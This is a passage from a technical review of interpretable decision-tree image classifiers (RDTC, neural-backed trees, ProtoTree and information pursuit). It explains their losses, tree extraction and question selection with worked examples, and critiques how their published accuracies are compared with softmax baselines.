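Alaniz and colleagues compare their loss to information gain, the measure many classical tree algorithms use to choose a split. The comparison is exact for a single step taken alone. But training minimises the sum over all steps, so the first question can have a lower immediate gain if it makes later questions more useful. CART cannot do this because it chooses one split at a time.

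With free features, the tree can also do well on this loss without being transparent. An image network that has already recognised the ImageNet category could number the 1,000 categories and put the binary digits of the recognised category's number into its list of answers. Ten questions would then identify the category exactly. The tree would match the softmax baseline, but a reader would learn nothing about the picture from its path. The loss does not penalise such a code, and the averaged loss even favours codes that halve the classes efficiently.

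The trees that training produced look more sensible than that. On CIFAR-10, the first free feature separates the animals from the vehicles. Later ones separate cars and trucks from airplanes and ships, and group cats with dogs and horses with deer. On ImageNet, the first split separates animals from inanimate objects. This is some evidence against arbitrary numbering, but similar classes also tend to have similar features in a trained image network, so a split that keeps them together is easier to learn. The labels "animal" and "vehicle" are also interpretations that people added afterwards. A feature that divides CIFAR-10 this way could depend on the shape of the object, or on whether the background is road, sky or water.

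### Tying the answers to names

In aRDTC, the loss has a second term, which compares the answer with the attribute's true value:

L = (1/T) Σ [ (1 − λ) × class loss(t) + λ × attribute loss(t) ].

The class loss is −log P(t) as before. The attribute loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the image network gives to the correct answer about the attribute requested at step t. The published formula uses the answer rounded to 0 or 1, but a wrong answer would then have an infinite loss, so the computation presumably uses the probability before rounding. The weight λ ranges from 0, which gives RDTC, to nearly 1. Alaniz and colleagues use 0.2 for their main results.

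Suppose the question is about stripes, the picture shows a tiger, the image network gives "yes" 70%, and the class module gives "tiger" 60% after the answer. With λ = 0.2, this step contributes

0.8 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 0.357 = 0.480

to the sum. If the image network had given "yes" only 10%, the attribute part would have been 0.461 instead of 0.071. Asking about an attribute that the network predicts badly is therefore expensive.

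The attribute term applies only to attributes that the tree module uses, so an unused attribute adds nothing to the loss, however badly the network predicts it. On CUB, aRDTC used a median of 38 of the 312 attributes. Alaniz and Akata see this as the advantage over training in two stages, where the network first learns to predict all the attributes and an ordinary algorithm then fits a tree to the predictions. Joint training can skip attributes that are hard to predict and concentrate on those that make good splits.

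The other 274 entries in the list are therefore of little use. The attribute term does not correct them, so someone who later wants to know whether the bird has a particular tail shape cannot rely on the entry with that name. The attributes named on the path are also selected for how well the image network could predict them, so they are not necessarily the ones an ornithologist would mention.

The attribute term takes its correct answers from the class, which caused the trouble with the white tiger. Alaniz and colleagues set an attribute to "present" for a whole class if more than half of the annotations agree. They show the same problem with a female Baltimore oriole, which lacks the male's black crown and gets the label "prothonotary warbler". In training, the accurate answer "no black crown" would count as an error. A network that first identifies the species and then outputs the attributes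 assigned to it would get a lower loss than one that bases its answer on the crown. The attribute term therefore names the answers, but it can also reward the early recognition that makes a path uninformative.

### Turning the recurrent network into a tree

During training, the Gumbel noise described earlier means that the same answers can lead to different questions. After training, Alaniz and colleagues remove the noise and always choose the attribute with the highest probability. The answers so far then determine both the next question and the class probabilities, so the finished classifier is a tree, though its branches have not yet been written out.

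The tree is recorded by running the training images through the model. Each image starts at the root. When it reaches a point no earlier image has reached, the procedure adds a node that stores the question and the class probabilities. If one class has a probability above 95%, the path ends. Otherwise the image moves left for "yes" or right for "no", and the procedure repeats at the next node. At test time, the stored tree replaces the recurrent network, so only the image network still has to run.

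Alaniz and colleagues state that the tree makes the same predictions as the network it came from. This is certain only for answer sequences that occurred among the training images. Suppose every training image that reached the question about black wings had the answer "yes". The tree then has no node on the "no" side, and the published procedure has no rule for a new photograph that gets the answer "no" to that question.

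One remedy is to return the most probable class at the last node reached, which keeps the tree as it is but ignores the newest answer. Another is to go back to the recurrent network, which produces a next question and class probabilities for any sequence of answers. The two remedies can give different labels. The recurrent network would have to extrapolate, though less than one might think, because its training involved random questions and changing answers and so covered many combinations that do not appear in the final tree.

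Alaniz and Akata suggest writing out every possible sequence in advance for their earlier version, but this removes the problem only for short paths. Four questions give 16 sequences and 6 give 64, but 34 give about 17 billion, most of which no picture would produce. CART avoids this problem because it accepts a split only if some training images go each way. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid it by never building the whole tree. They select each question when it is needed, which also allows paths far too long for a stored tree.

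The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, gives a rough idea of how often a new picture would take a path that is not in the tree. It divides the number of training images that are alone on their path by the total number of training images. If 300 of 6,000 photographs each had a path to themselves, about 5% of new photographs should take a missing path. The true share is likely to be higher, because the image network's answers fit the pictures it was trained on better than new ones. Missing paths are a greater risk for CUB than for ImageNet, because CUB has about 59 photographs per class in total, compared with 1,200 for ImageNet. A missing path could be useful in practice, as a sign that the combination of answers is unusual and a person should look at the picture.

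The published diagrams of the extracted trees do not help with this, because they show only the most likely path for each class, and for CUB and ImageNet they show only the first few decisions for some of the classes. The first decision in the CUB tree is whether the bird has white underparts. If it does, the next decision is whether its breast has a solid pattern. If it doesn't, the next is whether its belly is yellow. These attributes can at least be seen in a photograph, unlike a tiger's diet.

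### What the two memories contribute

The tree module tracks its position in the tree through the LSTM's hidden state and the explicit memory. Alaniz and colleagues removed each in turn. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the median number of distinct attributes or free features that the model used.

| Model and dataset | LSTM only | Explicit memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDTC, AWA2 | 97.7% (19) | 97.9% (57) | 98.0% (30) |
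| RDTC, CUB | 73.0% (50) | 77.2% (93) | 78.1% (42) |
| RDTC, ImageNet | 60.8% (159) | 71.6% (82) | 72.8% (46) |
| aRDTC, AWA2 | 97.9% (29) | 98.0% (37) | 98.1% (34) |
| aRDTC, CUB | 69.1% (32) | 76.4% (52) | 77.9% (38) |

The choice of memory hardly matters on AWA2, but on CUB and ImageNet most of the accuracy comes from the explicit memory, which keeps every answer unchanged until the end. An LSTM without it has to keep all earlier answers in its hidden state through about thirty updates, and it evidently loses some of them.

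Adding the LSTM to the explicit memory brings a smaller gain, 0.9 points on CUB for RDTC and 1.2 on ImageNet. It is less obvious why the LSTM helps, since it tracks the order of the questions and that order adds no information in the finished tree. The first question is always the same, and the answers so far determine each later one, so anyone with the full set of answers could reconstruct the path. The LSTM may help during training, when the questions are partly random.

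The LSTM also helps when the model repeats a question. A repeated question leaves the explicit memory unchanged, so if that memory alone determines the next question, the model will ask the same one at every later step. With an LSTM, the hidden state still changes, so the classifier can ask something different. This may partly explain why models with only the explicit memory used more distinct features than the full model in every row of the table. Alaniz and colleagues conclude that the LSTM keeps the number of features down, but the LSTM on its own did not do so on ImageNet, where it used 159 features, more than any other variant.

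The full model uses a median of only 42 free features on CUB and 46 on ImageNet. A reader who wanted to understand what RDTC tests for on ImageNet would have 46 yes-or-no features to study, but the tree is much larger. Any binary tree with a separate leaf for each of 1,000 classes has at least 999 decision nodes, so a tree of that size would use each feature at about 22 nodes on average. On CUB, the minimum is 199 nodes, or nearly 5 per feature.

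The same caution applies to the paper's size comparison. Alaniz and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of "distinct binary nodes" and report that RDTC needs up to ten times fewer than the soft trees of *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, which they trained at depths 1 to 12. A soft tree of depth 12 has 4,095 nodes, each with its own test. RDTC can reuse a learned test anywhere in its tree, and the plot appears to count that test only once. This count is a fair measure of how many tests a person would have to interpret, but not of how large a tree they would have to read.

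Reuse can also make a free feature harder to name, because the name has to fit everywhere the feature occurs. If free feature 17 appears at 20 nodes, it gives the same answer for a given picture at all of them, but the pictures that reach those nodes differ. It might separate long coats from short ones among dogs, and wood from metal among furniture. Named attributes are supposed to solve this, since "striped" should mean the same for a wren as for a sparrow.

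### What changed from the earlier version

Alaniz and Akata described a predecessor of the model, called XOC (Explainable Observer-Classifier) in the version with named features and IOC (Introspective Observer-Classifier) in the version with free features. Results for XOC and IOC appear under the same paper record as those for RDTC, so it helps to know how the two models differ.

The largest difference is that RDTC has an explicit memory and its predecessor, IOC, does not. IOC's LSTM receives only the answer at each step, h(t) = LSTM(h(t−1), d(t)), and a softmax layer predicts the class from the hidden state. This design is close to the one in the "LSTM only" column of the table, which suggests that IOC's weaker results on large datasets were at least partly due to the lack of explicit memory. The explicit memory also makes RDTC easier to inspect, because the input to its class module is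 a list of answers. The corresponding input in IOC also depends only on the answers, but it is a vector of unlabelled numbers.

The earlier and later models give the attribute loss the same weight relative to the class loss, but they write it differently. The earlier loss is the class loss plus λ times the attribute loss, with λ = 0.25. The later one multiplies the class loss by 1 − λ and the attribute loss by λ, with λ = 0.2, which gives the same ratio because 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Only the earlier model added Gumbel noise to the answers, so the same picture could get different answers during training.

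In an experiment that appears only in the earlier paper, Alaniz and Akata used the free features for zero-shot learning, in which a classifier must recognise classes absent from its training using only a description of each. Descriptions built from free features gave an accuracy of 54.1% on AWA2 and 43.6% on CUB. Human attributes gave 66.2% and 47.6%, and descriptions learned from Wikipedia by Word2Vec, a language technique, gave 41.0% and 25.9%. They take this as a sign that the free features have a meaning that carries over to new classes. However, they built each description by averaging the features' probabilities over many images, so it contains finer information than the yes-or-no answers on a decision path. Describing a class this way also requires photographs of it, which a list of human attributes does not.

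The image network's role in training may have changed too. XOC and IOC use the frozen softmax classifier described earlier. In the 2021 version, Alaniz and colleagues describe the image side and the tree module as trained end to end, and the image network runs inside each training step. Corrections from the tree could in principle change the features to suit the questions. But this network also starts out pretrained as a classifier, and the loss penalizes wrong class predictions after every answer, so it doesn't push the network to unlearn the classes.

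## Other sources of the questions: classifier weights, image parts and fixed lists

RDTC learns its questions together with the rest of the classifier. Other methods get them elsewhere. Neural-backed decision trees take them from the last layer of a trained softmax network, ProtoTree from small parts of the training images, and information pursuit from a list that a person wrote in advance. Neural-backed decision trees and ProtoTree store a complete tree that people can print before any new image arrives. Information pursuit stores no tree and chooses the next question after each answer.

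### Neural-backed trees: grouping the classes

Wan and colleagues start from a network that already works as a softmax classifier. In its last layer, the weights for "cat" form a vector as long as the list of features. Classes that look alike to the network tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The tree comes from these vectors in four steps:

1. Scale every class vector to length one and join the two closest classes into a pair.
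2. Keep joining the closest classes or groups until one group contains everything. The order of joining defines a binary tree with one leaf per class.
3. Give each inner node the average of the original class vectors below it.
4. At each node, compute the inner product of the image's features with the vector of each child (multiply feature by weight and add up the products). A softmax over the two results gives the probability of each branch.

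Suppose a network has three features and four classes, with the weights (4, 0, −2) for "cat", (4, 0, 2) for "dog", (1, 4, 0) for "truck" and (−1, 4, 0) for "bus". The truck and bus vectors have the most similar directions, with a cosine of 0.88, so they join first. Cat and dog join next, with a cosine of 0.60, and then the two pairs join at the root. The cat-and-dog node gets the average vector (4, 0, 0) and the truck-and-bus node gets (0, 4, 0).

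For a photograph of a dog with the features (0.5, 0.55, 1), the cat-and-dog node scores 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the truck-and-bus node scores 4 × 0.55 = 2.2, so the vehicles score slightly higher at the root.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Softmax baseline | 1.3% | 71.9% | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Tree: branch at the root | 45.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
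| Tree: branch at the second node | 1.8% | 98.2% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Tree: product along the path | 0.8% | 44.2% | 40.2% | 14.8% |

Hard inference follows the larger probability at each node, so it takes the vehicle branch and outputs "truck". Soft inference multiplies the probabilities along each of the four paths and picks the leaf with the largest product, which is "dog". In the comparisons Wan and colleagues report, soft inference was always at least as accurate as hard inference.

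The root makes this mistake even though the softmax baseline gives the two animals a combined probability of 73%. It does so because a node's score is the average of the class scores below it, and the cat score of 0 pulls the animal score down to 2.0. A picture that is clearly a dog and clearly not a cat can therefore get a lower animal score than one that could be either.

Because of the averaging, the tree also doesn't need the features, and Wan and colleagues' program runs it on the class scores alone. In a neural-backed tree, then, the image network has always scored every class before the first decision, and the path only regroups those scores.

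### Fine-tuning and naming the nodes

A network trained only as a softmax classifier has no particular reason to get the root right. Wan and colleagues therefore retrain it, or fine-tune it where they cannot reproduce the original accuracy, with a second term in the loss:

L = β × [−log P(correct class), softmax] + ω × [−log P(correct class), tree].

For the dog photograph, the first bracket is 0.33 and the second is 0.82. The weight ω starts at zero and grows steadily, to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, while β shrinks. This gradual increase helps because the tree term slows learning while the class vectors are still meaningless.

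On a dog photograph, the softmax term lowers the cat score, but the tree term raises it, because a higher cat score raises the animal average that is compared with the vehicle average at the root. The tree term raises the cat score at a rate of 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the dog score. Fine-tuning thus pushes the network to score "cat" above "truck" on a dog photograph, which makes the node that covers both animals usable.

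Wan and colleagues contrast this loss with hierarchical softmax, an older loss that penalises each decision on the correct path separately. They write that their loss puts more weight on early decisions, and it gave better accuracy. The two formulas are almost the same, however. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the 0.82 is 0.80 for the root plus 0.02 for the second node, and their version of hierarchical softmax divides this sum by the number of nodes. The difference in accuracy presumably comes from the weighting, or from something in the program that the formulas leave out.

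The last step is to name each node after the most specific WordNet concept that covers every class below it, such as "mammal" for cats and dogs. WordNet is a database of nouns arranged from general to specific. The name is a guess, because the clustering did not use WordNet. The clustering may put birds next to planes because both appear against the sky, although WordNet places birds with cats. Pencils and wires are both cylindrical, and fish and boats both appear in water, but WordNet mostly lacks concepts for such properties. Wan and colleagues therefore treat each name as a hypothesis and test it on classes that were not in the network's training data.

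How sensible the groups are depends on the network. A network with 97.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 produced a tree that separated all the animals from all the vehicles. A smaller network with 93.64% accuracy produced a tree that put airplanes, cats and frogs in one group.

The method suits someone who already has an accurate softmax classifier, has no attribute labels, and wants to keep the network's design unchanged. The tree takes little work to build and always has one node fewer than there are classes, so 999 for ImageNet. But its questions all have the form "is this more like these classes or those?", so following a path narrows down the list of classes but gives no description of anything in the picture.

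### ProtoTree: looking for a patch

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) presents ProtoTree, in which each node checks whether a small image patch, or something close to it, appears anywhere in the picture. The method is designed for tasks such as telling apart bird species or car models, where the classes share a general shape and differ in details.

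The image network turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and on CUB each cell holds 256 numbers. A node stores 256 numbers of its own, called a prototype. It measures the Euclidean distance from the prototype to each of the 49 cells and keeps the smallest, d. The probability that the patch is present is then

P(present) = exp(−d).

This is 100% at distance 0, 90% at 0.1, 50% at 0.69 and 5% at 3. The image goes right if the answer is "present" and left if it is "absent".

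ProtoTree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. Suppose the smallest distances found for these three parts are 0.05, 0.1 and 2.5, respectively. The model then gives a weight of 95% to the red chest being present, 90% to the black wing being present and 92% to the eye stripe being absent. The weight of the path is the product, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 79%, so the missing stripe counts as evidence for the species. ProtoPNet, which ProtoTree builds on, instead adds up weighted similarities to 2,000 prototypes, ten for each bird species.

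Only the nearest cell matters, so the patch can be anywhere in the picture. This solves the problem that limited Frosst and Hinton's raw-pixel tests to digits. Using only the nearest cell also means that training corrects just one of the 49 cells through each node.

Nauta and colleagues train the tree with soft splits and average the predictions of all leaves. They use gradient descent to adjust the image network and the prototypes. It gave worse results for the leaves, so each leaf instead adds up the share of each training image that it accounts for (r(ℓ) in Hehn and Hamprecht's expectation step). Nauta and colleagues do this after every small batch of images, which roughly halves the training time compared with a separate pass through the data.

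For CUB, the image network had already learned to classify photographs of plants and animals from another collection, iNaturalist. It stays frozen for the first 30 passes through the data and then trains along with the prototypes. Each grid cell is the output of many layers that mix neighbouring regions, so its 256 numbers can carry information from well outside the patch that the reader sees. For example, a cell labelled "red chest" might partly encode what kind of bird the chest belongs to.

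### Pruning, real patches and hard routing

For CUB, Nauta and colleagues start with a tree of height 9, which has 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either predict a single species or spread their probability almost evenly over all 200. An even spread doesn't help identify the species, so the researchers delete every leaf whose largest class probability is at most 1%, compared with 0.5% for a perfectly even spread. If they delete all the leaves below a node, they also remove the node and its parent, which no longer has two branches to choose between.

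Pruning removes 60.5% of the prototypes on the bird dataset CUB and leaves about 202. On a dataset of 196 car types, it removes 90.5% of the 2,047 prototypes and leaves about 195. Accuracy hardly changes on either dataset. The pruned bird tree is close to the minimum of 199 nodes. Each node has its own test, whereas RDTC reuses a median of 42 tests.

At this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers. To make it visible, Nauta and colleagues find the closest grid cell in the training images, replace the prototype's numbers with that cell's numbers, and display the corresponding patch of the photograph. The node therefore compares new pictures with the displayed patch. The replacement changes the prototype only slightly. On CUB, the average distance between a prototype and its replacement was 0.002, which lowers a 100% match to 99.8%.

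A reader still has to work out what the patch stands for, which could be a colour or a shape. Nauta and colleagues concede that it is not always clear why the model rates two patches as similar. One node used a green leaf to separate gray catbirds from black terns, because the terns in the training photographs are mostly surrounded by sky or water. Prototypes near the root are often harder to understand, probably because a single patch has to divide a large and varied group of species. In the terms used for RDTC, these prototypes are free features shown with a picture instead of a name.

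The trained soft tree can be made hard either by taking the leaf with the highest path probability or by starting at the root and turning right whenever a patch is more than 50% likely to be present. On CUB, the most probable leaf gave the same label as the soft tree for 99.9% of test images, and the step-by-step route did so for 98.7%. Paths averaged 8.3 decisions and ranged from 3 to 9.

This gap is much smaller than the one Panda and colleagues found for some Adaptive Neural Trees, probably because the leaves are nearly pure. If a species has a single leaf at depth 8, its probability can reach 90% only if the eight splits on the path average about 98.7%. The loss is therefore lower when the splits are decisive. At 98.7%, "present" requires a distance of about 0.013 and "absent" a distance of more than 4.3, so few images are near the threshold.

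ProtoTree is a reasonable choice when the classes differ in visible parts and nobody has labelled those parts. It is less suitable when the label depends on the overall arrangement of a scene, since no node can test for that directly. Combining five trees raises accuracy, but a reader may have to follow as many as 45 decisions.

### Information pursuit: the most informative question on a list

Unlike these two methods, information pursuit lets the user choose what the questions are about, because it starts with a list of questions that the user supplies. For CUB, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the 312 bird attributes. At each step, the method picks the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the class, given the answers so far. Geman and Jedynak introduced the idea in 1996 for tracking roads in satellite images.

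Entropy measures the uncertainty. For class probabilities p(k), it is

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k),

in bits. The mutual information between an answer and the class is the entropy now minus the expected entropy after the answer. An equivalent form is often easier to compute: the entropy of the answer minus the part of it that would remain if the class were known.

Suppose the answers so far leave tiger at 40%, lion at 30%, zebra at 20% and horse at 10%, an entropy of 1.85 bits. The two remaining questions are "does it have stripes?" and "does it eat meat?". If every answer were correct, the question about stripes would be better, because it divides the probability 60 to 40 instead of 70 to 30. But suppose the network answers that question correctly only 80% of the time, perhaps because many pictures are blurred, and answers the question about meat correctly 95% of the time.

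| | Stripes? | Eats meat? |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with the true answer "yes" | tiger, zebra | tiger, lion |
| Information if all answers are correct | 0.97 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Accuracy of the answers | 80% | 95% |
| Probability that the network answers "yes" | 56% | 68% |
| Entropy of the answer | 0.99 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Entropy left once the class is known | 0.72 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.27 bits | 0.62 bits |

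Information pursuit therefore asks about meat. If the answer is "yes", Bayes' rule raises tiger to 56% and lion to 42%, and leaves about 2% for zebra and horse combined. The question about stripes would now provide about 0.27 bits of information. Asking about meat again would provide none, because the network would give the same answer.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use two stopping rules. One ends the questioning when no question on the list would add more than a small amount of information, and the other when one class reaches a set probability, such as 99%. Either condition must hold for several steps in a row, so a brief spike in confidence does not end the questioning.

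The greedy rule, which picks the best question at each step, doesn't always lead to the fewest questions on average. Finding the strategy that does is NP-complete, so an exact solution is impractical for all but short lists of questions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that if every possible yes-or-no question is allowed, the greedy rule needs on average at most one more question than the best strategy. No such guarantee is known for a fixed list.

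### Why the tree is never stored

Classical tree algorithms such as CART can use the same information measure, but they estimate the probabilities by counting the training images that reach each node, and deep nodes soon have few or none. After 14 even splits, a tree has 16,384 branches, more than the 11,788 photographs in CUB. Information pursuit uses 14.7 questions per bird on average. It can go that deep because it uses a probability model instead of counts, so it can estimate probabilities even for a combination of answers that no training image had.

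Choosing each question only when it is needed also avoids the missing branches in RDTC's stored tree. However, a user can inspect only the path for each picture, whereas with ProtoTree they can inspect the whole classifier in advance.

The probability model in the 2022 version is generative, meaning it describes how likely each combination of answers is for each class. An image network first learns to answer all 312 questions from the training annotations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then fit a variational autoencoder, a network that models the answers as depending on the class and a short list of hidden numbers, z. They assume the answers are independent once both the class and z are known. This is weaker than assuming independence given the class alone, because z can represent something like poor lighting that affects several answers at once. They train the autoencoder on the image network's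 answers instead of the true attributes, so it also models that network's typical errors.

To choose a question, the program uses a random search called Langevin sampling to draw many values of z that fit the answers so far. For each candidate question, it averages the predicted answers over these values, class by class, and computes the mutual information from the averages. It then picks the question with the highest mutual information, reads the answer and updates the class probabilities.

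For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, the first five answers were a perching shape, an all-purpose beak, a yellow belly, no yellow throat and no yellow upperparts, which left only four likely species. The sixth answer made the two with black breasts less likely, and the seventh, about the colour of the back, ruled out tropical kingbirds. After nine answers, the model was 99% confident.

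The fixed list determines the wording of each question, but not what information in the image the network uses to answer it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assign attributes to whole species by majority vote, so training encourages their image network, like aRDTC's, to recognise the species first.

On MNIST, the answer to each question is the pixels at a given position, so the answers don't come from an image network that could have recognised the digit beforehand. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the method needs 5.2 questions on average to reach 99% confidence, but each answer consists of nine pixels. Only the version with single black-or-white pixels uses yes-or-no questions, and it needs 21.1 of them. The best possible tree for ten classes needs 3.4, so restricting each question to one pixel makes the path about six times as long.

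### Training a network to pick the question

Because of the sampling, the generative version takes about 47 seconds to choose one question on MNIST. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to 0.11 seconds by training a network to pick the question directly.

Their version has two networks. The question-picker receives the answers so far and gives every question on the list a score, and the classifier receives the same answers plus the new one and predicts the class. Both networks take a vector with one place for every question and a mask over the places that are still unanswered. Training minimises

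−log P(correct class | answers so far, new answer),

averaged over images and over sets of earlier answers. The choice of the top-scoring question has no gradient, so they use a form of the straight-through estimator.

The best possible question-picker under this loss maximises mutual information, even though the loss has no term for it. With an ideal classifier, the expected loss after an answer is the remaining entropy. In the tiger example, that is 1.85 − 0.62 = 1.23 bits after the question about meat and 1.58 bits after the one about stripes. The entropy before the question, 1.85 bits, is the same whichever question comes next, so the question that minimises the loss also maximises the information.

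Ideally, the networks would train on the sets of earlier answers that occur in use, but those sets depend on the question-picker, which hasn't been trained yet. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore start with random sets. They draw a number between zero and the length of the list, then draw that many questions at random. With 312 questions there are far too many combinations to cover, and most would never occur in use. So in a second phase they use the current question-picker to generate the sets and fine-tune both networks on them.

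The result resembles RDTC, but the variational version, like all information pursuit, chooses each question based only on the next answer, whereas RDTC's loss covers the whole path. The variational version also keeps the answers fixed, while aRDTC trains the image network and the questions together.

For CIFAR-10, the list contains 49 overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels. For one picture of a dog, the first patch showed the snout, and the model favoured "cat". After a patch showing the left ear, its confidence in "dog" rose above 99%. The classifier receives only the patches it has selected, so it cannot have recognised the dog beforehand. But the answers are blocks of colour pixels rather than yes or no, and it is as hard to see how the network gets from a snout to "cat" as it is in any other image network.

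The generative version may still be preferable when training data are scarce. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected this, and a generative method did slightly better on two sets of patient records with about 500 training examples each. The variational version is the natural choice for larger datasets. Either version suits a field with an established vocabulary, such as medicine or ornithology, where users want explanations in their own terms and will accept paths of 15 or more questions.

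Someone still has to write the list and label the training images. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) automates both steps. GPT-3, a language model, writes the questions, and CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, answers them. No one has to annotate the images, but the explanation is only as accurate as CLIP's answers.

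### Unreliable answers

The variational question-picker learns which questions are informative on average, but not whether the answer can be trusted for a particular image. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about lymph nodes that aren't visible in the scan. The image network still answers yes or no, and the classifier treats that answer like any other.

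EUAV-IP and IUAV-IP both estimate the uncertainty of each answer but use it differently. In EUAV-IP, the explicit version, the classifier ignores every answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the question-picker is unchanged. In IUAV-IP, the implicit version, the question-picker receives the uncertainties of all possible answers along with the answers so far, and learns to balance how informative a question is against how reliable its answer will be. The loss adds a penalty for every question on the path that the image network answers wrongly, so training requires the true attributes. IUAV-IP stops only when the confidence is high and has barely changed over the last few steps.

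In one ultrasound image, the original method classified a malignant breast tumour as benign after asking two questions that the image network answered wrongly. Both new versions avoided those questions early on and reached the right diagnosis. On Derm7pt, a collection of skin images with 38 possible questions, the penalty and the stopping rule together cut the average path from 27.1 to 23.5 questions. All the experiments use medical images, so it is unclear how much the method would help with images of birds or everyday objects.

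The uncertainty is measured either by the entropy of the predicted answer or by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the image network several times with random parts switched off. Dropout worked better. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues suggest this is because it adds two kinds of uncertainty. The average of p(1 − p) over the runs measures ambiguity in the image, and the variance of p between runs measures gaps in what the network has learned. But this sum always equals m(1 − m), where m is the average of p. For example, runs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.143 + 0.107 = 0.25, the same as three runs of 0.5. The advantage must therefore come from averaging over several runs, not from treating the two kinds separately.

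Neither measure can detect an error that the network makes with confidence. When a wrong answer is compared with a right one, the dropout measure assigns more uncertainty to the wrong one in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The implicit version is also somewhat less transparent. In ordinary information pursuit, the first question is the same for every picture, and the answers determine all later questions. In IUAV-IP, the choice of question also depends on a list of uncertainties that are not part of the path. Two pictures with identical answers so far can therefore get different next questions, and a reader who sees only the questions and answers cannot tell why. The uncertainties may differ between classes, so the choice of questions can carry information about the class that is not in the answers.

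### Refining the concepts

When CLIP answers the questions, it represents both the picture and a phrase such as "black stripes" as vectors, and the answer depends on how well the two align. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, point out that CLIP learned from noisy pairs of pictures and captions, so its vector for a phrase may point in slightly the wrong direction.

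They start from IP-OMP, a faster form of information pursuit that works with these vectors. It picks the concept that aligns best with the picture, removes the part of the picture's vector that this concept accounts for, and repeats the search on the remainder. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, choosing concepts this way is the same as maximising mutual information. Liang and colleagues prove that even small errors in the concept vectors can increase IP-OMP's prediction error.

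To address this, they train the concept vectors along with the classifier but keep each one within a fixed distance of its starting point. In the experiments the limit is 0.1 for vectors of length one, which allows a rotation of about 6 degrees. A larger limit gives more room to improve accuracy, but the vector for "black stripes" could then drift towards whatever helps classification. Before training, the method also spreads the vectors apart, because CLIP's vectors for different phrases lie close together. The limit seems to apply from these new positions, so it doesn't restrict how far this spreading moves a concept from CLIP's original meaning.

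For images, Liang and colleagues replace the sequence of questions with a classifier that compares the picture with all concepts at once, sets weak matches to zero and passes the rest to a linear layer. About 11 concepts per picture remain active on CIFAR-10 and 49 on ImageNet. Like the sparse softmax layers of Wong and colleagues, the classifier adds up evidence and has no decision path. The refined vectors could in principle also supply answers to a model that picks questions one at a time, but Liang and colleagues do not test this on images.

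## Accuracy against softmax when the features are learned freely

A classifier with freely learned features can use whatever yes-or-no questions give the best accuracy, so its results show how much the yes-or-no format by itself reduces accuracy. Neural-backed trees belong in this group because Wan and colleagues name the nodes only after they have built the tree. But the published accuracies are hard to compare because the models differ in much more than their trees.

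### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing the accuracy of two classifiers is fair only if both use the same image network. Wan and colleagues report that their neural-backed tree beats its strongest competitor on ImageNet by 15 points, with 76.60% against 61.29% for Network of Experts, a shallow tree from 2016. But their tree uses an EfficientNet, which reaches 77.23% with softmax, while Network of Experts uses the older AlexNet, which reaches 56.55%, a difference of 20.7 points. Compared with its own softmax baseline, the neural-backed tree lost 0.6 points and Network of Experts gained 4.7.

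The right baseline for a tree is the network whose features it uses, because two networks of the same design can differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning. IOC scored 93.12% on CIFAR-10 with features from a ResNet-18, which is 0.10 points above the ResNet-18 that Alaniz and Akata trained and 1.85 points below the one that Wan and colleagues trained. On ImageNet, Wan and colleagues compared IOC with a ResNet-152 that had 78.31% accuracy and reported a gap of 17.5 points. The ResNet-152 that supplied IOC's features had only 73.01% accuracy, so the gap to that network was 12.2 points.

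Extra training has to be equal too. Neural-backed trees add a tree term to the loss, and this term changes the image network, which can still run with its ordinary softmax layer afterwards. Wan and colleagues did this for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. These are their results with a WideResNet, a larger network than ResNet-18:

| | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
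| Softmax, ordinary training | 82.09% | 67.65% |
| Softmax, trained with the tree term | 82.87% | 68.51% |
| Tree, soft inference | 82.97% | 67.72% |
| Tree, hard inference | 82.21% | 64.39% |

With soft inference, the tree is more accurate than the ordinary network on both datasets, and the claim that these trees "match or outperform" neural networks is based on this comparison. When the softmax layer is trained with the same loss, the tree's lead on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 0.88 points to 0.10, and on TinyImageNet the tree is 0.79 points behind. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra loss term, which helps the softmax layer about as much as it helps the tree.

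The trees should be tested with hard splits, because a reader who follows one decision at a time is following the hard tree. In the table, hard inference lowers accuracy on TinyImageNet by another 3.3 points. A paper's description of its model does not always make clear whether it tested hard or soft splits. Marton points out that Deep Neural Decision Trees, a design from 2018, test one feature at a time like a classical tree but still use soft splits in their standard form.

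A single training run can give a misleading accuracy. Over five runs on ImageNet, IOC's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.58 points, so one run could easily have given 57% or 64%. Alaniz and Akata froze the image network before they trained IOC, so this spread probably reflects only the training of the questions and the tree. Retraining the image network for each run could increase the spread.

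The last requirement is a second control, a plain decision tree that CART builds on the same features. If this tree is already nearly as accurate as the softmax baseline, a new method that matches the baseline is only a small improvement over CART.

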